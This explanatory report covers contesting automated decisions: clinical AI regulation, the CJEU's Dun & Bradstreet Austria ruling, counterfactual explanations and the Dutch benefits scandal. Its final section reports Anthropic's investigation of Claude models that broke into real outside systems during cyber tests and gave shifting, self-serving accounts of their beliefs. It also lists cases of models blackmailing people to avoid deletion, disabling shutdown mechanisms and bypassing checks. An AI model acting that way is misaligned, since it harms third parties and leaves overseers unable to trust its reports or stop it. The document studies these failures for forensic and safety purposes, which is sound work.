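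However, the people who found the asthma rule were developers deciding whether to release a model, and they had time to think. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help developers and auditors find faults. They object to relying on explanations when treating an individual patient, and the experiments mostly support that objection. Neither side addresses people who want an explanation to challenge a decision.

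### What the FDA asks makers to disclose and report

Singh said in 2021 that the Michigan results pointed to a need for more oversight of clinical software. The FDA does not regulate all of this software. US law exempts some software that advises health professionals if it meets several conditions, including that the professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

The FDA relaxed its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency will now tolerate a single recommendation from an exempt tool if only one is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* reads the revision as favouring the information most relevant to a decision over a detailed account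 of the algorithm. That is sensible because clinicians have little time. But the exemption relies on professionals catching a recommendation's errors when they can review its basis, and the experiments give little reason to believe they will.

The FDA published draft guidance in January 2025 for AI products that count as medical devices. It encourages makers to explain in clear labelling what the AI does, its limitations and how to use it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Makers would also document how they validated the device and plan to manage its risks. Michelle Tarver, who runs the FDA's device centre, said in April 2026 that makers should validate an algorithm in the population it is meant for, MedTech Dive reported. Such validation is useful to a hospital, but it can't replace figures from the hospital's own wards. The guidance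 is still a draft, and the FDA has made finishing it a priority for the 2027 fiscal year, as Taylor reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026).

Makers can also get advance approval for planned changes to a device, so they don't have to apply again for each update. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that a plan for such changes includes performance requirements, and labelling or notification requirements. Users need to know about an update because the old threshold may not suit the new version.

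The FDA's general reporting rules for medical devices apply after harm occurs. A maker has 30 days to report that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would likely do so if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the maker must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Hospitals must report deaths to both the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker.

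These rules work best when somebody notices that the device has failed. If a sepsis model raises no alert and the patient dies, staff may see only a death from sepsis. The Michigan team recognised the missed cases as model failures by comparing thousands of patients' scores with their outcomes. The 2025 draft addresses monitoring devices already in use, and in August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for public comment on how to monitor devices that use generative AI.

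## Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what a refused customer needed to contest a score

A doctor who distrusts a sepsis alert can ignore it, but a customer refused by an automated credit check has to persuade someone else to change the decision, usually without knowing how the system reached it. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law for national courts, ruled on what a company must tell such a customer. The case began when a phone company refused someone a contract costing €10 a month.

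### A good score and a refusal

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice calls the customer CK. A mobile phone operator refused her a contract because an automated assessment had found that she was not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that specialises in such assessments, had carried it out.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that anything beyond what it had already told her was a trade secret. It had given her a score and said that certain social and demographic data about her had "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that nobody could understand from this how the company had arrived at the score.

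That ruling was final, but CK still got no explanation. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had done enough, although the company had told her nothing new since the ruling. CK sued again, this time in Vienna's administrative court, which asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert listed four things:

- the personal data the company had used, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex
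- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the company had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so she could check whether the company had told her the truth.

She had good reason to check, because the score the company had sent her indicated very good credit, yet she had been refused on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. The Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice in February 2022 and waited three years for an answer.

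### What the Court required

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that significantly affect someone and are made by a machine alone. When it allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, Article 22 gives that person the right to have a human step in, to give their own view and to contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, as Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) describe in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*.

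The Court of Justice held that it does. In a 2023 case about the German agency SCHUFA, the Court had already ruled that producing a score can itself be a decision if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it. In such cases, a credit agency can't argue that it only supplied a number and the phone company made the decision.

According to the Court of Justice, the main purpose of the information is to let people contest the decision. A company must therefore explain, briefly and in plain language, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data, so that the person can understand which data it used and how. It must do this even if its system is complicated. It can't just hand over a formula or describe every step of the calculation, because most people could not understand either.

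The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much different data would have changed the result. A company can find this out with a causal test.

A formula can still help somebody check what the company says, which is why the Vienna expert had asked for it. The Court dealt with checking in other ways. CK could use her general right of access to see whether the data about her were correct. If the company had made a separate profile for the phone operator, she was entitled to that too, and to an explanation of why it differed from the score she had received. If the company considered some of the information a trade secret, it had to give it to the data protection authority or a court, which would decide how much CK could see. An Austrian law had generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, but the Court ruled that EU law does not allow this blanket exception.

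Within two weeks the Austrian data protection authority wrote to the trade body for financial service providers to alert its members to the judgment (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025).

### Four true explanations of one refusal

A *counterfactual explanation* describes what would have had to be different to change a decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed using them under the GDPR in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They take little work to produce because a company only has to change the inputs and run the model again.

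Suppose a phone company accepts every applicant who scores at least 56 points. Lena scores 50.

| Factor | Rule | Lena's record | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | 1 point per €100 | €2,400 | 24 |
| Time at current address | 4 points per full year, up to five years | 1 year | 4 |
| Payment history | 30 points, less 10 for each missed payment | 1 missed payment | 20 |
| Neighbourhood | 0 to 10 points, depending on how many residents repay their debts | A poor area | 2 |

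The company could truthfully tell her any of the following:

- With an income of €3,000, she would have scored 56 and got the contract.
- With three years at her address, she would have scored 58.
- Without the missed payment, she would have scored 60.
- In a neighbourhood worth 8 points, she would have scored 56.

The first two show Lena how she might get a contract later but give her nothing to dispute. The third would be the most useful if the missed payment belonged to someone else with the same name. The fourth might support a complaint of discrimination if most of her neighbours were from one ethnic minority. A company that wanted to avoid a dispute would tell her about her income.

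*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) discusses this problem, which other philosophers have named "explanation hacking". Programs that generate counterfactuals usually look for the smallest change that would reverse the decision. That doesn't solve the problem, because somebody still has to decide whether €600 more a month is a smaller change than two more years at an address.

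Huang and Grote also point out that an explanation that helps someone get a better decision next time will seldom help to overturn the last one. People need to know about things they can change, such as their income, to improve their next application, but to show discrimination they often need to know about things they can't change, such as their age or ethnicity. They may also need to know about combinations of these. A hiring model might reject a black woman, and still reject her if she were a white woman or a black man, but accept her if she were a white man. With ten such characteristics, each with one alternative, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to check.

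One proposal is to let people ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions, with help from a case worker who knows what to ask. The limit is needed because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) proposes a similar right to test a decision with changed inputs before going to court, without seeing the model's internals.

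Lena could use such a right to ask about the missed payment, but only if she knew it was on her record. Huang and Grote accept that for mistakes in the data, it is easier and better to show people their records and ask whether they are correct.

### Evidence that would justify a reversal

Even a surprising explanation may not be a reason to change a decision. Suppose an applicant learns that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. She rightly finds this absurd and concludes that the model is faulty. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) proves for several common explanation methods that such a conflict with common sense shows at most that the model is wrong about somebody with similar data, so it may still be right about her.

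They expect the same of mechanistic interpretability, though they don't analyse it. They are probably right, because a mechanism that gives some applicants the wrong score may give others the right one. Someone would still have to work out what score a model without the fault would have given the refused customer.

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a company by its own standards. The first is *incorrect data*. If Lena proves that the missed payment wasn't hers, the company's model would accept her, so the company could keep refusing her only if it doubted the model.

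Another is *overruling evidence*, information that the model did not use. If a program flags a student for cheating, the student might produce handwritten notes and early drafts. A model with a fixed list of inputs can't take these into account, so a person has to.

The third, *predictive multiplicity*, means that equally good models reach different decisions about the same person. Developers make arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random numbers it starts with. Suppose the phone company replaced its points table with a trained model, and could have trained 100 equally accurate versions, of which 70 would refuse Lena and 30 would accept her. Her refusal would have depended partly on luck, which a company would find embarrassing to defend. Whatever the right decision is, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her. That doesn't give her refusal a 30% chance of being wrong,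 because if the refusal is right, the 30 wrong models are the ones that would have accepted her.

A company could provide all this evidence without knowing how its model works internally. It would need accurate records, a way for people to submit new information, and, for the third kind, enough computing power to train the other models. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to such evidence, but the Court of Justice did not go that far in CK's case.

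### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

CK was refused a phone contract, whereas the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. Many fell into severe debt. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

The authority used a model trained on past cases to choose which applications its officials should check. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials who checked an application got no information about why the model had given it a high risk score. They therefore could not have explained the selection to a parent.

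The parents lacked three things:

- **Reasons.** The authority often didn't tell parents which documents were missing or what they had done wrong.
- **Files.** Some parents who asked for their files received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out.
- **An effective remedy.** The authority read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit if they could not account for part of their costs. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted this reading until October 2019.

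The lack of a remedy probably did the most harm. For example, a clear letter and a complete file would have shown a mother who had received €9,000 that the problem was €300 of her own share of the costs, which she could not prove she had paid. She would still have owed the full €9,000, and until late 2019 the courts would have agreed.

Reasons would have helped parents who had the right papers but didn't know which ones the authority wanted. Complete files would have helped lawyers show that officials had stopped benefits for whole groups of families, such as the customers of one childcare agency, without examining each case. A parliamentary committee concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) that lawmakers, officials and judges had all violated basic principles of the rule of law.

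A better understanding of the model could have spared some parents an unfair check. But investigators could see from the model's list of inputs that it used citizenship, and the Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory without studying the model's internal computation. Parents whom officials picked by other means would have faced the same demands.

### A newer right that few people can use yet

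The EU's AI Act contains its own right to an explanation, in Article 86. People can ask the organisation that used an AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on them and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring and decisions about public benefits.

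Unlike the GDPR, Article 86 clearly covers decisions a person makes based on an AI system's output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* points out that if an employee reviews an automated refusal and refuses again, the second decision is no longer fully automated, so the GDPR's safeguards may not apply to it. But Article 86 doesn't itself give anyone the right to have a decision changed.

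Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed much of the AI Act that July, left this date alone but moved the rules that classify these systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027. Since the right exists only for high-risk systems, people probably can't rely on it before then. Even then, the Act will not cover older systems until their design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Until the Act covers the system that scored them, someone in CK's position has to use the GDPR.

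### Do explanations help people challenge decisions?

Researchers have mostly studied whether explanations make people feel fairly treated. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Yurrita and colleagues showed 267 people a scenario about loan applications, varying whether applicants got an explanation, whether a human oversaw the process, and whether applicants could contest the outcome. Participants thought the lender informed applicants better when it gave an explanation, and they thought the procedure was fairer when applicants could contest the outcome. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight made a difference, perhaps because participants had no reason to think the overseer would change anything.

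The style of an explanation seems to matter less. *It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage* (2018) reports three studies that compared four styles. The style affected people's sense of justice mainly when they could compare several, but a real applicant normally sees only one. The decisions were hypothetical, and participants could not appeal or ask for a human review.

Feeling fairly treated can also work against someone with good grounds for a challenge. In *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020), 165 people rated how correct an image-recognition program's answers were. Some also saw examples meant to explain each answer. The explanations raised the average rating of wrong answers from 1.62 to 1.82, but made no reliable difference to right answers, which averaged about 4.7 either way. The effect is small, and the participants had nothing at stake, but it suggests an explanation could make some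 people more willing to accept a mistaken refusal.

In workshops for *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), one American participant said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal." Another participant thought an explanation might show that there was no reason to appeal. That saves time if the decision was right, but a misleading explanation may discourage someone from making an appeal they would have won.

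An explanation also has to persuade whoever hears the appeal. For *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), researchers asked eight American judges to think aloud while they considered risk scores for people awaiting trial. They also saw counterfactuals showing how a different record would have changed the score. At first the judges mistook these for corrections to the defendant's record. Once they understood, they ignored them, because their job was to judge the real defendant. The counterfactuals changed none of their decisions. But the judges were not hearing complaints about the score, and they might have paid more attention if a defendant had used a counterfactual to show that it was wrong.

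None of these studies followed people through real appeals, so there is little direct evidence on whether explanations help anyone overturn a decision.

### False reasons

Many lawyers think a right to an explanation does little good without a practical way to contest the decision. Gyevnar and colleagues cite Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale's warning about the "illusion of a legal right", in which companies can keep making poor automated decisions as long as they explain them. On this view, a refused customer needs reasons she can answer and a person with the power to reverse the decision. The Dutch scandal supports this, since many parents whose cases reached a judge still lost. So does CK's case, in which the City of Vienna could have enforced the ruling but accepted the company's word.

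But reasons are useful only if they are true. CK had received reasons of a sort, and they described a customer with excellent credit. Even a reviewer with the power to reverse the refusal might have found nothing in that score to correct. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that when a government agency uses AI to explain its decisions, the explanation should give the actual reasons rather than a later justification meant to discourage appeals. It adds that officials' own written reasons have the same problem, because courts can't easily see how an official reached a decision.

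Unlike an official, a model can decide the same case again with one fact changed and no memory of the first decision. In CK's case, a court's expert could enter her data into the model, see whether the result was a refusal, and then change whichever factor the company had called decisive. If the result stayed the same, the company's explanation would be doubtful. The test works equally well for a neural network whose internal computation nobody understands.

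Changing an input to see whether the decision changes is less useful when a model relies on something that is not among its inputs. A model that never receives a person's ethnicity may still infer it from a name and an address, so an expert has no ethnicity input to change. Interpretability researchers might find an internal signal that tracks ethnicity, switch it off, and see whether the model still refuses the customer. That could help her prove what happened in her own case. For a complaint on behalf of a whole group, it would usually be easier to compare how often the model refuses similar applicants from different groups.

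Any such check depends on using the model that produced the customer's score. A company could give the court a newer version, or a formula it never used for that customer. The Vienna expert's request for a year of other people's scores would have guarded against this, because a false formula would be unlikely to reproduce them all. Those scores are personal data, so under the Court's ruling a judge or the data protection authority may have to do the checking for the customer.

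## Claude's intrusions into real systems: a developer revises its explanation

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic tested the reasons its own Claude models had given, much as a court's expert can test a credit agency's reasons by changing one fact and running the model again. Anthropic had first based its explanation of a set of intrusions on what the models wrote about their situation. It withdrew that explanation six weeks later, partly because one model turned out to act much the same whether or not it admitted that it might be doing real harm.

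### The July explanation

During cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into the real systems of several outside organisations. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find secret information on a fictional company's computers. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises.

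Anthropic looked for similar intrusions by its own models after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July, had identified three incidents by the next day, and started notifying the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed anything. They urgently needed an event record to find out what the models had taken or changed, and Anthropic had the transcripts.

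In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model during a test, and an alignment failure is a fault in how the model itself behaves. On this account, Claude mistook real systems for part of the exercise because it had good reason to think it was offline.

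Anthropic also said that the incidents were consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, recognised that its target was a real company and carried on. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, but then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. The newest, an unreleased research model, stopped when it realised that its target was real.

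Most of the planned fixes concerned the tests. Anthropic wanted to check every connection before a test began, watch runs as they happened, and state which systems were off limits. But it didn't entirely excuse the models. It said the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed, and promised more training to address this.

### The September explanation

On 9 September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) replaced this account. The company regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now named two faults in the models. *Biased reasoning* is a tendency to interpret evidence selectively in ways that justify what the model is doing, and *recklessness* is a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could cause harm.

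Anthropic also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. The July search missed this incident because it overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says the cause "was not a model deciding to break out". That is right about how Claude got online, and Anthropic agrees that a properly sealed environment would have prevented all four incidents. But closing the connection alone would not have changed the behavior that made an open connection dangerous.

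### Four ways to find out why

Anthropic used four methods to explain what the models did.

| Method | What the researchers did | Limits Anthropic stated |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the chain of thought | Compared what a model wrote before each action with what it did | Models don't write down everything they are thinking |
| Follow-up questions | Cut the transcript at a chosen point, inserted a question and collected the model's answers | Answers change with the wording and may be biased |
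| Resampling | Edited the transcript, re-ran the model from that point many times and counted how often it still did harm | Edited scenes are imperfect copies, and a model may just be continuing earlier misbehaviour |
| Interpretability tools | Looked for mismatches between a model's internal state and its words or actions | One tool can invent content, and the other only scores single words |

Reading the chain of thought and asking follow-up questions both depend on the model knowing why it acted and reporting it honestly. Resampling and interpretability don't, but Anthropic is less certain about them because their results are sensitive to how researchers set them up. It trusts the chain of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them.

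This ranking is surprising because the company had just withdrawn a conclusion it drew from the chain of thought. A familiar method is easier to read, but what the model writes can still be false. The most persuasive results in the September assessment come from comparing what the same model wrote or did under two different conditions. Anthropic used language models to grade most of the outputs, and it has the most confidence in comparisons of this kind because a grading error should affect both sides about equally.

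### Evidence that Mythos 5 could recognise

Anthropic worried most about Mythos 5, which had published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. If the July account was right, the model could not tell the real internet from a simulated one, or was at least honestly confused.

To test this, Anthropic showed each output that Mythos 5 had received during the run to a separate copy of the model without the history. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. In the original run, Anthropic found only three cases, about 1% of all actions, in which the model clearly labelled new evidence as a sign of the real internet. The model described the output as part of the simulation in 72% of actions and did not address whether it was real in 27%.

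So Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence. But the gap between 79% and 1% probably overstates its bias. The researchers asked the copies directly whether each output was real, while nobody asked during the run. The copies also saw the outputs without the earlier context, in which Anthropic had said there was no internet access. A model that has been told this has some reason to read an ambiguous sign as part of a simulation, but much less reason to keep doing so through almost 1,900 actions.

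When asked follow-up questions shortly after it committed to its plan, the model acknowledged in up to 88% of answers that its actions might affect real systems. That figure fell to roughly 15% within about 200 actions and was close to zero when the model carried out the plan. Late in the run, the software condensed the transcript to make room, and the figure rose back to about 40%. This suggests that the accumulated history helped keep the doubt out of the model's answers.

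The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers normally and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note. When it acknowledged possible harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it reversed itself and said the environment was certainly simulated, and in only 7% did it stop or scale back. In one exchange it first put the chance of a real target at 5%, then called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 2% at most. Anthropic points out that when two answers contradict each other, at least one cannot be an honest report of what the model believed.

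Resampling provided the strongest evidence against the July explanation. The researchers went back to the moment before Mythos 5 committed to its plan and added signs that the internet was real, such as genuine certificate information. The share of re-runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. If the model had been acting on a belief that it was in a simulation, more doubt should have led to fewer harmful actions.

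When the researchers added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet, however, Mythos 5 never went ahead by the original route, although in 22% of re-runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Together, the two results fit a model that needed near certainty before it would stop. This fault is more specific than being fooled by a simulation, and worse in a system that can reach other people's computers.

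The researchers also tried reminding Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to access. It stopped in 90% of re-runs when the reminder came last in its context, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns after the reminder. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects that a model's own recent activity creates a kind of momentum, and found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely.

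### What stopped each model

The three models had done similar things, but different changes to the transcript stopped them.

| Model | Effect of making the target look more or less real | What stopped it reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Hints in either direction made no clear difference | A flat statement that the host was on the public internet |
| Research model | Stopped in 5.5% of re-runs, and in none if the company looked fictitious | Reasoning that began by stating that the company was real |
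| Opus 4.7 | No difference | An instruction saying that access was prohibited |

Opus 4.7 said in 89% of its answers that the company it was attacking was real, and in 75% it also said that the attack was authorised. It had found a company with nearly the same name as the fictional target and assumed that the organisers had arranged for that company to take part. When the researchers asked who had given permission, it conceded every time that it had no permission. Adding a record that showed a long-established business made almost no difference, but a notice that access was not permitted cut the share of re-runs in which it touched the system from about 69% to 23%. A developer who trained this model to recognise real websites would have been fixing an ability that already worked, as AECL did with the switches on the Therac-25.

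The hopeful pattern in the July account also did not hold up under resampling. When Anthropic re-ran the research model from the point where it had recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so its good behaviour in the original run may have been luck. Anthropic adds that a model with a small chance of stopping at each step might still stop eventually if the steps are fairly independent, but it does not know whether they are.

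No event record could have shown this, because the record contained only one run, and the model stopped in that run. Because models' decisions involve randomness, investigators can't expect one replay to repeat the original, and *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cites work that treats this randomness as a fundamental limit on reconstructing what an AI agent did. But a developer deciding on a repair needs to know what a model usually does, and many re-runs show that better than a perfect replay would.

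Some of the evidence still supports the July view that the tests were badly designed. The research model had begun searching elsewhere after its assigned target shut down automatically. In re-runs where the researchers gave it a command to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it always gave up within four turns of losing the target. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to end its task after accidentally making its target unreachable, but the command failed because of another misconfiguration. The model tried to give up seven more times. Anthropic has studied that incident less closely and considers it the least worrying of the four.

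### Reading the models' internal state

Anthropic used two interpretability tools. The natural language autoencoder describes a model's internal state in words, and the template lens measures how closely that state resembles the average state before a given word in a body of text.

In sentences where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the template lens registered words of doubt such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, against 8.2% in a matched comparison. The autoencoder produced descriptions indicating that the environment was real for 44 (19%) of the 234 actions in which the model explicitly described it as simulated, although nothing in the surrounding text indicated this. It is hard to judge how much this result means without knowing how often the autoencoder gives the same signal when the environment really is simulated.

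The researchers also applied the autoencoder to answers in which Mythos 5 said that its actions were harmless. In 103 of 2,430 answers (4%), its descriptions consistently mentioned rationalising, for example "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic suggests that the tool may simply have described the text, since the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation.

For the research model, the tools found a consistent sign of rationalising at one point in the original run, after the model had established that its internet access was real. They found no sign that the model was hiding a belief about its surroundings.

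Anthropic called the interpretability evidence inconclusive on its own and "weakly suggestive" that Mythos 5's statements did not fully reflect its internal beliefs. The evidence agreed with the results of the follow-up questions, which is some reason to take it seriously, but the repair does not seem to have depended on it. Without the two interpretability tools, Anthropic would still have had the out-of-context comparison, the contradictory answers and the resampling, and would very probably have reached the same diagnosis.

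The tools were used to examine whether Mythos 5 in some sense registered that it was on the real internet while writing that it was not. The other methods could not settle this question, because written statements are inconclusive when they contradict each other and the same action can follow from different beliefs.

### Mistake or misalignment

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, argues that the answer to such a question should determine how the model is fixed. It uses the term *model forensics* for finding out why a model took a bad action. It classes a bad action as a *mistake* if the system caused harm without realising it, and as *misalignment* if the system knew it was going against the user's intent and went ahead anyway.

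Suppose a developer catches a model deleting the code that monitors it. If the model was confused, perhaps while trying to make the program faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If the model meant to escape monitoring, it will look for a way around the filter, and the developer needs stronger and more expensive safeguards.

The post lists ten alarming behaviours that turned out to have more ordinary explanations:

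- Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who threatened to delete it in 86% of runs. The figure fell to 18% when researchers removed an instruction to consider what the situation meant for its goals.
- Models solving mathematics problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down. They stopped doing so once researchers made clear that the instruction to allow shutdown took priority.
- Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results after researchers inserted false, defamatory content about Anthropic. It had taken the content for a malicious instruction, which it had learned in training to ignore.

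These cases are good evidence that developers shouldn't infer a motive from an action alone. But the post chose them to make that point, so they don't show how often the innocent explanation is right. The post also uses "benign" broadly. In one of its ten cases, an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, took overly aggressive actions because its drive to finish the user's task outweighed its caution. In September, Anthropic cited reckless actions by the same model as an earlier form of the misalignment it had found in the intrusions.

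One investigation in the post shows how to study a model's failure without looking inside the model. Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, had to make a small change to a program, but a check blocked the change because the code already contained errors. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors, against its instructions. The investigators wanted to know whether it was avoiding work or had misunderstood the task. It took the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as they would expect if it was avoiding work. When they asked it about the situation in the third person, it never said that the errors should be left alone, so it had apparently understood the task. They then let it choose how widely its work would be reviewed. It was no more likely to choose a narrow review after cheating, so they found no substantial evidence of a cover-up. They add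 that they could easily be wrong, since the model may have recognised the test or misunderstood it.

*Model Incrimination*, the paper behind the post, provides six test environments in which models behave in concerning ways, so that investigators can practise.

Anthropic's explanation of the Claude incidents changed from an innocent one to a more worrying one, the reverse of what happened in the ten cases. The incidents also fit the two categories poorly. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real but seems to have assumed that it had permission, which is something like a careless mistake. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading in its reasoning, but it still calls the behaviour misaligned. It also calls the model's assessment of its surroundings negligent, because Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether they were real. Courts have long had words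 for people who don't check because they would rather not know. Developers need similar middle categories, because neither of the two standard repairs fits. Better information changed what Mythos 5 wrote more than what it did, and a clear instruction worked, but its effect faded within a few turns.

The post concedes that human-like motives may be the wrong way to describe a model, which might represent a belief at one moment and not the next. If that was true of Mythos 5, there may be no single answer to whether it knew.

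Model forensics also requires the transcript, a copy of the files the model was working with, and a close replica of the environment. Investigators can't return the live internet to an earlier state, so when Anthropic re-ran these incidents over several turns, it had another Claude model simulate the responses.

Developers also need a chain of thought they can read, because it gives them their first ideas about what to test. This source could become less useful. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published between the July and September accounts, disclosed that a fraction of the company's training runs had accidentally trained on the chain of thought. Anthropic tries hard to avoid this because it might teach a model to hide its reasoning. If future models reason less openly, developers will need another source of ideas about what went wrong, and interpretability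 tools are an obvious candidate. An unreliable reading may lead to a wasted experiment, but without any leads investigators wouldn't know which experiments to run.

### Looking for a root cause in training

Even a perfect account of what happened inside Mythos 5 would not have explained how the model came to be that way. Anthropic examined the model's training to learn this, but did not find a single root cause.

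It first built 12 simulated scenarios that tended to provoke biased reasoning and scored each model from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 had a median score of 4, while its two successors, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, both had a median of 1. But several older models did worse than Mythos 5, so the test doesn't explain why Mythos 5 was behind the most serious incident.

The researchers then searched records from reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks to earn rewards. They found mild biased reasoning in roughly 2% to 4% of practice runs across five models. This reasoning did not become more common during training, which suggests that the rewards were not directly reinforcing it.

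A rarer pattern looked more like the intrusion. In about 0.025% of its practice runs, Mythos 5 did something reckless, dishonest or destructive on a mock website or application and justified it by saying, correctly, that the setting was simulated. Many of these tasks were faulty and could no longer be solved in the intended way. Anthropic suggests that because so much training takes place in simulations, models may learn to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. This is plausible, but the pattern became less common during Mythos 5's training, so it is not clear that training taught the habit.

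The clearest finding concerned Anthropic's decision to leave out some practice tasks designed to teach models where to stop. For example, a task might be impossible, and a model would be rewarded only if it accepted failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Weak evidence at the time suggested that the tasks made models lazy. Anthropic now thinks they probably didn't, and calls leaving them out a mistake.

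To test this, the researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through its reinforcement learning, when its median score for biased reasoning was 6, and trained it with a broader set of such tasks. Its score fell to 2, compared with 4 for the version Anthropic released. The experiment tested the causal effect of a training decision, but it doesn't show exactly what the rejected version would have done, because that version had fewer and earlier tasks of this kind. Still, it gave Anthropic something it could change without knowing which parts of the network produced the bias.

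### How the repair changed

By the end of August, Anthropic had added several safeguards. If a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, a monitor now blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company moved its riskiest tests to stronger isolation. It asked outside testers to verify that their environments are sealed and that every task can be solved. It also asked them to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment that may turn out to be false.

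All of this made sense under either explanation, and most of it follows from the July explanation. The results with reminders suggest that a written limit might become less effective over a run of a thousand actions or more. But the researchers gave those reminders to models that were already close to doing harm, and a clear rule at the start might keep a model from heading toward harm at all.

After revising its diagnosis, Anthropic added fixes to the model itself. It now tests models before release for the behaviours it found, including with exercises that can be solved only by going out of bounds. It is also expanding the training that rewards a model for stopping, and says it will not accept the same compromise between alignment and usability in more powerful models. Under the July account, it would have had little reason to revisit that compromise. Some of the work on training began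 in April, before Anthropic knew of any of the incidents, when it froze changes to its practice tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults, including ways to earn a reward by cheating.

Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise to see how newer models would behave. It ran the simulation 150 times and counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action.

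| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Opus 5 | 31% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% |

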